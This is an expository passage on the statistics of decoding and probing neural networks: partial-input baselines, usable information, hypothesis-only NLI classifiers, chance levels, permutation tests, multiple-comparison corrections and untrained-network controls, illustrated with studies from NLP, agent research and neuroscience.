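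Leaving out one input at a time is no safer. In the XOR case, accuracy falls to chance whichever input is missing, so each seems to carry all the information. With the copies, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, so neither seems to carry any. Seeing the whole pattern requires training on every subset of the inputs. That takes four sets of runs for two inputs and 1,024 for ten, so experimenters have to group the inputs when there are many. Hooker and colleagues instead removed larger and larger shares of the inputs, since a sudden drop in accuracy can show that the last of several redundant inputs has gone.

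Feng and colleagues built a version of the XOR case into a language dataset with three possible labels. They added one code word to the first sentence of each pair and another to the second. The two words together determined the label, but each word on its own appeared equally often with all three labels. A decoder given both sentences could therefore get every label right from the code words alone, while the code words didn't help a decoder given only one sentence.

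*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) describes a game in which the combination arises naturally. Two agents must each go to the landmark that matches their own colour. Each can see only the other's colour, but they can exchange messages. A recurrent network takes in one agent's observations and actions, including the messages that agent sends, and learns to reconstruct what the other agent sees and does. Since the other agent sees the first agent's colour, the reconstruction includes that colour, and was right more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

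When Papoudakis and colleagues retrained the network without the agent's actions, or without its observations, the agent earned significantly less reward. They attribute this to the network learning from how the partner reacts to particular messages, so it needs both the message and the reaction as input. Because they compared rewards rather than decoding accuracy, the result supports this explanation only indirectly.

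A recurrent classifier trained on the agent's observations and actions identified which of ten fixed strategies the partner was using in the colour game, where the strategies used distinct messages. It couldn't tell the strategies apart in two other games.

### Usable information for single cases and single inputs

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the comparison of inputs into a measure that works case by case. As in the usual estimate of usable information, they fine-tune one model, g′, with the input and another, g, with an empty input. The pointwise usable information in a held-out input x about its label y is

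PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

The estimate of usable information is the average, over all held-out cases, of how much less surprising the right answer becomes when the model is given the input.

For example, in the toy case with three 70% cues, a model without cues gives each value of *z* a probability of one half, so the true value has a surprise of 1 bit. If all three cues agree, the best model gives the value they indicate a probability of 0.927. The pointwise information is then 1 + log₂ 0.927 = 0.89 bits if that value is right, and 1 + log₂ 0.073 = −2.78 bits if it is wrong, because the cues lowered the probability the model gave to the true value. Averaging over all rounds, including those with split votes, gives the 0.305 bits calculated earlier.

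Strongly negative cases can reveal labelling errors. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One of its ten hardest test sentences for the language model BERT was "Cynthia chewed.", which was labelled ungrammatical and scored −3.51 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged this label and some others in the list to be wrong. The measure was fairly stable across models on the sentence pairs in SNLI, with correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, where there was less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65, so the value for a single CoLA sentence depends considerably on the model.

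They then altered the input to isolate particular features and fine-tuned BERT again on each version. Each SNLI example is a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral". The table shows the average pointwise information in bits for each label.

| What BERT receives | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
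|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Only the hypothesis | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only the premise | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Only the words the sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Word order contributes little, although it can determine whether one sentence implies another. The premise gives almost no information by itself, which is expected because the dataset's writers produced one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. But adding the premise to the hypothesis raises the information by 0.51 to 0.72 bits. The premise's score alone therefore understates its contribution, as A's score does in the XOR case.

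Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to measure what one input adds to another. If B is the baseline input and X is the one of interest, the additional usable information is

I_V(X → Y | B) = I_V([B; X] → Y) − I_V(B → Y)

where [B; X] means that the decoder receives both. They train one decoder on B and X together, and another on B with zeros in place of X. In the XOR case, A adds 1 bit to B. If A and B are copies, A adds nothing. These additional amounts do add up correctly: the information in A alone plus what B adds to A equals the information in both. The shares can depend on the order, though, since with two copies the one that comes first gets all the credit.

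Conditional probing can change what researchers conclude about a network's layers. Many words have only one possible part of speech, so a decoder can often identify it from the word itself. A layer that represented the part of speech only for ambiguous words would contain exactly the information missing from the word itself. But it would score poorly on its own, and subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's could even give a negative result.

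Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to study the two upper layers of the language model ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline result from each layer's gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, about half the apparent decline between the layers. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model, information about part of speech that wasn't in the word vectors also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

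The same calculation can rule out an explanation for a score. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of information about the label that BERT could use. A list of 50 potentially offensive words supplied 0.490 bits. The words still added 0.482 bits when the decoder already had a sentiment label, so they do more than show whether a tweet is positive or negative.

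Zhang and colleagues used such comparisons to build ten tests for datasets. They call a feature sufficient if the rest of the input adds no information to it, and necessary if the feature adds information to the rest. Each copy in the redundant case is sufficient but unnecessary, and each input in the XOR case is necessary but insufficient. They call a feature exclusive if the rest of the input alone is uninformative, and say that an exclusive feature must be sufficient. The XOR case is a counterexample. A is exclusive because B alone is uninformative, but A is insufficient because it can't predict the bit without B.

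### Hypothesis-only decoders

The best-known experiments with restricted inputs come from language inference, the task in SNLI. A decoder that sees only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to tell whether an unseen premise implies it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs from the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which has more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

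The writers' habits made the labels predictable from the hypotheses alone. To contradict a premise, they often used words such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because the writers added details such as a purpose. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), an earlier study found that hypothesis-only decoders did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that such decoders also succeed when language models write the hypotheses.

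Later researchers used the same architecture for the full and the restricted input. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and got 88.28% accuracy with both SNLI sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis-only accuracy is only about three points above the simple word classifier's, which suggests that most of the clues are in individual words and short phrases.

They then gave BERT the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and accuracy rose to 74.6%. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the last noun of its premise was "camera". Adding this word let BERT correctly answer "contradiction", probably because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. A person would learn little from it. This kind of shortcut depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a decoder given only the hypothesis can't detect it.

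A high hypothesis-only score shows that a network could get many answers right without the premise. Researchers disagreed about whether networks that read both sentences ignore the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got them right. A leading model that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis, but the pairs the classifier got wrong may be harder for other reasons too.

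Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They selected SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only decoder, or a simple word-based one, had labelled correctly. Then they rewrote only the premise so that the right answer changed. A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences could succeed only by using the new premise. It gave the new answer in at least 76% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the answer changed from neutral to entailment. A word-based model that read both sentences did so in 16% of cases overall. RoBERTa did use the premise, though the clues in the hypothesis sometimes outweighed it.

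In other cases, training does make a network depend on the shortcut. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied language models that read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step where it went wrong. The makers of one set of 311 logs had introduced an error into each, and in 310 of them the faulty step was the last one with any written reasoning from the agent. Choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. GPT-4.1, with no training on these logs, found the error in 58.8% of them.

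Xu and Gao fine-tuned two smaller language models on the logs, and both scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, and the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, lost 31 to 36 points, but it had lost only 4.5 before fine-tuning, with the same architecture and inputs. A copy trained to recover a variable can therefore come to depend on a clue that the original barely used.

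A restricted copy can also match the full copy because the full copy performs poorly. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset collected in three rounds. On the second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 42.6% and 41.5% with only the hypothesis. These similar scores don't show that the premises were irrelevant. The researchers showed that the training data was good enough for RoBERTa to do well on other datasets, and attributed the result to the difficulty of the test questions. Comparing subsets reveals little about what the inputs contain unless the model scores well on the full input.

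### Probing agents for what they know about a partner

A study of cooperating agents illustrates how activation probing differs from training a copy. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The networks were rewarded for the soup-making, never for predicting anything about the partner. Partners differed in two hidden variables, how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve.

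The researchers trained agents under three conditions. In the main one, the agent worked with many partners and could decide which job its partner did. In another, it always had the same partner. In the third, it had many partners but no control over their jobs. After training, the researchers recorded the agents' activations with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 episodes for each combination. For various times *t*, they averaged the activations from the start of the episode up to *t* and trained linear probes to predict each speed from these averages. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 episodes and tested them on the other four. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe to predict the true speeds from random numbers.

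The probes did no better than this baseline at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose in all three conditions as the agents interacted with their partners. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs, followed by agents that had trained with a single partner, and lowest for agents that couldn't assign jobs. The researchers concluded that agents learn to represent a partner's abilities when they can act on that knowledge.

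The rise within each episode is good evidence that the activations came to reflect the partner's speed. It doesn't show that the probes would work for new partners, because the training and test sets both included episodes with the same 46 partners. The researchers also kept only the best of five trained agents for each layout, so the comparison between conditions doesn't show how much agents vary between training runs.

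The conditions are also hard to compare because what an agent sees depends on what it does. An agent that can't assign jobs may see less of how its partner performs at each. Its activations might contain less about the partner because it received less information or because it failed to retain it. Training a fresh copy of the network on each agent's recorded observations, with the partner's speeds as labels, would help separate these explanations. If the copies did equally well in all three conditions, the difference would probably lie in what the agents retained.

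Copies would also help interpret a further experiment with "blind" agents, which received only their own position, orientation and held object. Their partners differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents model their partners even without seeing them. But the higher totals could also come from a strategy that works reasonably well with any partner. If a copy restricted to the same inputs could recover the partner's competence, then the inputs contain enough information to model the partner, and a probe could test whether the agents had formed such a model.

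## Chance level and tests with shuffled labels

A decoder's accuracy means little unless we know the chance level, which is what the decoder would score on average if its input carried no information about the hidden variable. For this reason, Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on random numbers. The chance level isn't always one divided by the number of classes, and in a small experiment a decoder with a useless input can score well above it by luck.

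### Guessing without the input

If the toy case's hidden bit is 0 in 80% of rounds, a decoder that always answers 0 is right 80% of the time. Guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability is right 50% of the time, and guessing 0 in a random 80% of rounds is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The chance level for accuracy is therefore the share of the most common class.

*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) treats chance as the best expected score that a classifier can reach without using the input. The expectation is taken over random orderings of the test set, because for any single ordering, some fixed list of guesses is perfect.

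Real classifiers can end up giving the same answer for every input. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* reports one that averaged 72.7% accuracy over 100 random splits of a breast cancer dataset, yet recognised 100% of the positive cases and 0% of the negative ones. A linear classifier had nearly the same accuracy, 73.8%, but recognised 92.9% of the positive cases and 25.5% of the negative ones.

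Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. It separates the constant diagnosis, which scores 50%, from the linear classifier, which scores 59%. Any constant answer scores 1/k when the test set contains k classes, whatever the class mix. The AUROC's chance level is also the same for any class mix, at 0.5.

Even with balanced accuracy, it helps to calculate what guessing would achieve. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained linear probes to tell from a language model's activations how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. The four labels were "favors", "challenges", "unresolved" and "wrong target", the last meaning that the evidence concerns a different question. No test prompt had the label "unresolved", so guessing uniformly among the four labels gives an expected balanced accuracy of 25%, while always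 choosing the same one of the other three labels gives 33.3%. The probes reached 65.4% to 65.9% on three models.

The test prompts came in 49 pairs with identical evidence and different questions. In each pair, the right answer was "wrong target" for one prompt and either "favors" (25 pairs) or "challenges" (24 pairs) for the other. A decoder that used only whether the evidence sounded good or bad could get every "favors" and "challenges" prompt right and every "wrong target" prompt wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, slightly higher than the probes'. Kong and Li therefore also counted the pairs in which the probe got both prompts right, a count that would be zero for such a decoder.

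The chance level for the 25 "favors" pairs is about six, because someone who chose between "favors" and "wrong target" by tossing a coin would get both prompts right in a quarter of the pairs on average. The probes got both right in 18 to 21 pairs. The best of three classifiers that used other representations of the text did so in four, which is no better than chance.

### How far luck can carry a score

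The chance level is an average, and a finite test set produces scores on either side of it. If a decoder guesses among c equally common classes on n independent test cases, the probability that it gets at least z right is

P(z) = Σ C(n, i) (1/c)ⁱ (1 − 1/c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from z to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. By convention, researchers call a score significant if this probability, the p-value, is at most 5%. With two classes and 20 cases, guessing gets at least 14 right 5.8% of the time and at least 15 right 2.1% of the time, so significance requires 15, or 75%. With 100 cases, 59 are enough.

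The first three columns of this table follow from thresholds in *Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015). The last column gives the probability that a two-class decoder with a true accuracy of 60% will reach the required score.

| Independent test cases | Needed with two classes | Needed with four classes | Probability of detecting a true 60% (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
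| 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) | 13% |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 16 (40%) | 32% |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 33 (33%) | 62% |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 86% |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 142 (28.4%) | over 99% |

Combrisson and Jerbi wrote for neuroscientists, who often have only a few dozen trials per person and have sometimes treated any two-class accuracy above 50% as a finding. They generated 100 sets of pure noise, randomly divided each into classes and trained several common classifiers. With small samples, two-class accuracies reached 70% or more. They also decoded brain recordings made before any stimulus appeared, which shouldn't contain information about the stimulus.

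With a large test set, even a small advantage over chance can be statistically significant. For example, an accuracy of 51% on 10,000 cases is significant when chance is 50%. A low p-value is evidence that the input carries some information about the variable that the decoder can use, but it doesn't measure how far the accuracy is above chance.

Accuracy also isn't the most sensitive test for a relation. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences between two groups that a direct statistical comparison would detect.

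### Related cases and overlapping folds

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and that the decoder was not trained on anything closely related to them. Suppose an experimenter labels each of 50 documents by tossing a coin, then gives that label to all 20 sentences in the document. If they split the 1,000 sentences at random, nearly every document has sentences in both the training and the test set. A decoder that recognises documents by their topic or style can then score close to 100% on held-out sentences, even though the labels are random.

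Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, showed the same problem with simulated brain scans. They generated random neural activity and passed it through a model of the blood-flow response that scanners measure. This response is slow, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. The simulated experiment alternated between two conditions in 32-second blocks, so neighbouring scans usually had the same label too. When they trained a linear classifier on a random 80% of the scans and tested it on the rest, its average accuracy was well above the 50% expected from random activity. The effect was worst when there were few scans and many measurement points in each. When they trained on some whole blocks and tested on others, the typical score fell to 50%.

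Activations from two steps of one episode in a recurrent network resemble each other and often share the hidden variable, so the experimenter should split the data by episode, document or subject, whichever is the largest unit within which cases are related. Kong and Li derived eight training prompts from each of 18 study scenarios, 144 in all. When they used cross-validation for tuning, they kept all eight prompts from a scenario on the same side of every split. Each of the 49 test pairs described a different study.

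Grouped splits remove the bias from the average score, but individual scores still vary widely. In the block-wise simulations, scores between 60% and 70% on noise were not unusual. The binomial formula doesn't describe this spread correctly under cross-validation, because the folds share training data. With five folds, each decoder trains on four-fifths of the cases, and any two decoders have three-quarters of their training cases in common. A quirk in the data that skews one decoder's score is likely to skew the others, so the scores aren't independent, as the formula assumes they are.

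One of Schreiber and Krekelberg's experiments had 15 blocks of each condition. They tested every block ten times, each time alongside a different block of the other condition, and entered all 150 results into a binomial test. With this method, 16% of the noise datasets came out as significant instead of the expected 5%. A t-test across the folds also produced too many false positives, even without the repetitions. Error bars that show the variation between folds are misleading for the same reason.

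The binomial test can err in either direction. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, analysed brain signals from 16 patients with disorders of consciousness. Accuracy was significant in three patients by the binomial test, but in only one by a permutation test. In a comparison of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the result was significant by the permutation test but not by the binomial test.

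### The permutation test

A permutation test doesn't need a formula for the scores that luck produces. It generates them, using the experimenter's own data and analysis.

1. Run the whole analysis with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases and leave the inputs as they are. Any real relation between them is now gone.
3. Run the whole analysis again with the shuffled labels and record the score.
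4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one) / (B + 1).

If the inputs carry no information about the labels, the true arrangement of labels is just one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the true arrangement belongs in the list. Without the added 1, p could be zero, but no finite number of shuffles can show that chance would never produce the score.

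With B shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so it takes at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05, 99 to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001. Kong and Li report p = .001 after 1,000 shuffles for all three models, which means that no shuffled score reached the true one in any of them. More shuffles might have given a smaller p.

If the labels can be arranged in only M ways, p also can't be smaller than 1/M, as *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) points out. For example, the labels of six documents, three from each class, can be arranged in 20 ways, so p can't be smaller than 0.05. The minimum is usually 0.10, because swapping the two labels everywhere usually leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the true arrangement ties with its mirror image. Even thousands of sentences from these six documents would not lower the minimum.

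The shuffled scores also show the chance level for the analysis. If 80% of the cases share a label, the shuffled accuracies will tend to be near 80%. Schreiber and Krekelberg recommend plotting the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores next to the result, since a line at 50% doesn't show how high accuracy can get by chance.

Experimenters can also shuffle only the test labels, without refitting the decoder. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes the two procedures. Shuffling only the test labels tests whether that particular decoder does better than chance. To test whether any decoder can be learned from these inputs, the experimenter has to retrain with shuffled labels each time.

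### Which labels to move together

A shuffle should produce arrangements of the labels that would be as likely as the true one if the inputs carried no information about the labels. Shuffling labels individually doesn't do this when cases are related. In Schreiber and Krekelberg's noise data, neighbouring scans tended to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, so scores with the true labels varied widely around 50%. Shuffling the labels scan by scan broke up these runs, so the shuffled scores varied too little and too many of the true scores looked significant. When they moved the labels of whole blocks instead, exactly 5% of the noise datasets were significant at the 5% level. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) likewise finds that shuffling labels freely across batches of dependent examples gives an invalid test.

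For a label that is constant within an episode, document or subject, the experimenter therefore reassigns labels between these units, and every case in a unit receives the same new label. In the study of cooking agents, where the test episodes involved no new partners, a probe might have recognised each partner and recalled its speed. A baseline of random numbers can't rule this out, because random numbers don't identify anyone. Giving each partner the speeds of another partner in all its episodes would be more informative, since a probe that only recognised partners should do about as well with the swapped speeds. (Control tasks use a similar idea to measure memorisation.)

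Other labels change within a unit. In *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns*, people remembered several sounds during each scanning run, and the researchers shuffled the labels only within runs, so differences between runs affected the true and shuffled scores alike. If the label changes slowly, as when a patient responds to treatment for a long stretch and then stops responding, an experimenter can shift the whole label sequence by a random amount and wrap the end round to the beginning. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* used this circular shift for each patient because an ordinary shuffle would have destroyed the long stretches and exaggerated the gap between the true and shuffled scores.

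Shuffling can also hold a second variable fixed. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* shuffled labels separately among correct trials and among incorrect trials. This removed only the relation being tested and preserved any relation between neural activity and reward.

### Rerunning the whole analysis

Every step that uses the labels should be repeated after each shuffle. Suppose an experimenter has 50 cases with 10,000 activations each and keeps the ten activations that correlate best with the labels. Among so many, ten will correlate well by luck, even in noise. If the experimenter picks them using all 50 cases before cross-validation, the held-out cases will have influenced the choice, and the accuracy will be too high. Shuffling the labels only after this selection would leave the score for the true labels inflated but not the scores for the shuffled labels, so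 noise would seem highly significant.

*Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* avoids this by shuffling the diagnoses 1,000 times and repeating the whole analysis after each shuffle, including the ranking and selection of brain regions. Repeating the selection makes the p-value fair, because selection then inflates the accuracies for shuffled diagnoses in the same way as the real one. The real accuracy is still inflated unless the selection uses only the training part of each split.

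The same applies to tuning. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix explain that reporting only the lowest cross-validated error from several settings gives a biased estimate, because that error was selected for being the lowest. Kong and Li fixed the strength of their probes' regularisation, which penalises large weights, before they looked at the test set. Choosing the strength on the training scenarios instead raised the number of recovered pairs for Qwen3-8B from 21 to 29 and changed the other two models' results by at most one pair. When they ran a permutation test on a version with tuning, they repeated the tuning in every shuffle.

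Their shuffling procedure fits the structure of their data. They randomly permuted the four labels within each of the 18 training scenarios, so that "favors" might become "unresolved" throughout one scenario and "wrong target" throughout another. Prompts that shared a label within a scenario still did, but the labels no longer had consistent meanings across scenarios. They then refitted the probe and scored it on the test set, leaving the test labels and pairs unchanged. They did this 1,000 times for each model and applied the formula above separately to balanced accuracy and to the number of recovered pairs.

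In *Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains optimal coding at moderate arousal*, Papadopoulos, Jo and colleagues (2024) used the activity of neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex to decode which of five tones the mouse was hearing. Each tone had the same number of trials, so chance was 20%. For each time window, they shuffled the tone labels 100 times and took the 95th percentile of the shuffled accuracies as the threshold. The true accuracy was an average over 50 splits of the data, but each shuffled accuracy came from a single split. Accuracy varies more for a single split than for an average of 50, so the threshold was probably stricter than necessary.

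### Searching over layers

Papadopoulos and colleagues summarised each recording by its peak accuracy across time windows, but their threshold applied to a single window. This mismatch hardly matters in their data because the peaks were far above the threshold. It would matter with weaker results, and the same problem arises when researchers probe every layer of a network and report the best accuracy.

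If none of a network's 32 layers carries the variable and the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, assuming independent tests. The best layer's accuracy is also misleading, because with two balanced classes and 100 test cases, the highest of 32 independent chance-level accuracies averages about 60%. Real layers aren't independent, because each computes its activations from those before it. The true figures are therefore lower, but they can still be far above those for a single test.

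*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. It tests many combinations of layer and direction in the activations for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and a number of them reach p < 0.05. (Networks with random weights are also a useful comparison in their own right.)

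The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 32 layers each one needs p ≤ 0.0016. A permutation test needs at least 639 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first product above 5%. Kong and Li used it for their three models, which turned each p of .001 into .003. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It suits a broad survey in which a few errors are tolerable.

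Bonferroni's and Holm's methods are stricter than necessary when layers resemble each other, but a permutation test can account for the resemblance. In each shuffle, the experimenter applies the same shuffled labels to every layer and keeps only the highest score. The experimenter then judges each layer's true score against these highest scores. In *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*, researchers tried ten settings of a classifier, reran all ten in each of 10,000 shuffles and compared the true accuracies with the best accuracy from each shuffle.

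Choosing the layer on separate data avoids the need for a correction. The experimenter compares the layers on validation cases, picks one and tests only that layer on cases not used to choose it. Kong and Li went further and chose one layer and one token position before evaluating anything on the test set, so they can't say whether another layer would have done better.

### Comparing two inputs

Many decoding experiments compare scores, for example between two layers or between copies of a network trained with and without one of its inputs. Finding that only one of two scores is significantly above chance does not establish a difference between them. Suppose a decoder gets 59 of 100 balanced cases right from input A and 57 from input B. Only A's score is significant (p = 0.044, against 0.097 for B), but the scores differ by just two cases. Schreiber and Krekelberg note that researchers often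 make this comparison implicitly, and that it requires a direct test of the difference.

The test is more sensitive if both decoders face the same cases, because hard cases then count against both. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where exactly one decoder is right. If A alone is right in a cases and B alone in b, the statistic is

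χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Suppose A gets 400 of 500 cases right and B gets 380. If A alone is right in 30 cases and B alone in 10, then χ² = 400/40 = 10, which is strong evidence for A. If the numbers are 110 and 90, then χ² = 400/200 = 2, which is not significant. The accuracies are 80% and 76% either way.

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. When they come in groups, a paired bootstrap is safer and shows how large the difference might be. Kong and Li drew 49 pairs at random from their 49 test pairs, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in balanced accuracy between two inputs on that sample. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. On Qwen2.5-7B, reading the full prompt gave a balanced accuracy 0.339 higher than reading it without the evidence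 (interval 0.238 to 0.440) and 0.161 higher than reading the evidence alone (interval 0.047 to 0.275). Both intervals exclude zero, but the second ranges from a slight advantage to a large one.

These intervals account for variation in which test pairs the researchers wrote, but not for variation in training, since Kong and Li fitted each probe once, on one training set. The random starting point hardly matters for a linear probe, which has a single best fit, but it can determine the result for same-architecture decoders. For example, five copies given the full input might score 81, 78, 80, 76 and 79%, and five given a restricted input 77, 80, 76, 78 and 75%. The full input scores 1.6 points higher on average, but a single run of each could have favored either one. An interval that covers both kinds of variation requires training several copies per input and resampling both the copies and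 the groups of test cases.

A pilot experiment can show how much data a comparison needs. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly draw samples from the test data, apply McNemar's test to each and count how often it finds a difference. They pool the counts over several random seeds, and they want the test to find a difference in at least 80% of the samples. If the pilot shows a gap of only half a point, they suggest first checking whether there is any difference, because more data won't help if there is none.

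A reliable difference in score can arise because one region or layer supplies more measurements than another. In Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulations, a region with more measurement points always gave a higher accuracy, although each point carried the same amount of signal. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* (Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard, 2014) cites a case from real brains, in which researchers could decode the direction of motion as accurately from a motion-sensitive area as from the earlier visual areas only when they used the same number of measurement points from each. Layers of a network can also differ in width, so a comparison between them should use equal numbers of activations and training cases, or at least report what happens when they are equal.

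## Comparison with untrained networks

A permutation test can show that a layer carries information about the hidden variable, but not that training put it there. A network with random weights also computes its activations from the input, and a probe can often read the variable from them well above chance. As a control, researchers therefore repeat the decoding analysis on a network of the same design with random weights, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to training.

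### What random layers do to their input

Suppose the recurrent network in the toy case never trains, so that *A*, *U* and *c* keep their random starting values, and suppose these values are small. The function tanh then hardly changes the numbers it receives, and the final activations are approximately

h₃ ≈ Ax₃ + UAx₂ + U²Ax₁ + constant

The third cue adds the pattern *A* to the activations, the second adds *UA* and the first adds *U²A*. If the network has at least three units, none of these random patterns is a combination of the other two, except by coincidence. A linear probe can therefore learn to separate the cues, add them up and take the majority, which the network itself doesn't do. With cues that are right 70% of the time, the probe recovers *z* in 78.4% of rounds, which is the best attainable score.

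The same reasoning applies to larger inputs. When a layer has at least as many units as inputs, multiplying the inputs by a random matrix mixes them without losing information, and a linear probe can undo the mixing.

A random layer can even make a variable easier to read. For example, a linear probe on two fair coins does no better than chance at telling whether they match. If the coins first pass through three tanh units with random weights, a linear probe on those units can tell perfectly, barring a coincidence in the weights. The coins have four possible outcomes and the probe has four adjustable numbers (three weights and a constant), so it can give each outcome any score, including a high score whenever the coins match. This is harder for larger problems. Twenty coins have over a million outcomes, so a linear probe would need far more random units to read an arbitrary rule about them.

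Engineers use the effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's random connections fixed and train only a readout, much as an experimenter trains a probe.

### Random networks and recorded neurons

Najafi, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) trained mice to judge whether a series of clicks and flashes came at a high or low rate, in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Subnetworks Are Equally Selective during Decision-Making*. They recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the posterior parietal cortex and used linear decoders to predict each mouse's choice. The decoders predicted choices about equally well from excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the neurons they connect to, and from inhibitory neurons, which lower it. Najafi and colleagues concluded that experience had wired the two types into subnetworks that each favour one choice.

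Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, asked whether a network without such wiring would give the same results. They simulated 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, connected any two with a probability of 20%, and set the connection strengths at random, without training the network. On each trial, some excitatory neurons received pulses at random times, averaging either 8 or 16 per second. A linear decoder then predicted the rate from the 420 neurons that had not received the pulses directly.

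The decoder's accuracy ranged from 69% to 86% across the random networks, compared with about 70% to 85% in the recorded mouse neurons. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons were again about equally informative. The decoder can distinguish the two pulse rates because a recurrent network amplifies some patterns of activity more than others. The two rates excite the amplified patterns to different degrees, so they produce different activity across the population. Pehlevan and Sompolinsky had also found, in the earlier theoretical paper *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* (2014), that randomly connected neurons can respond selectively to stimuli.

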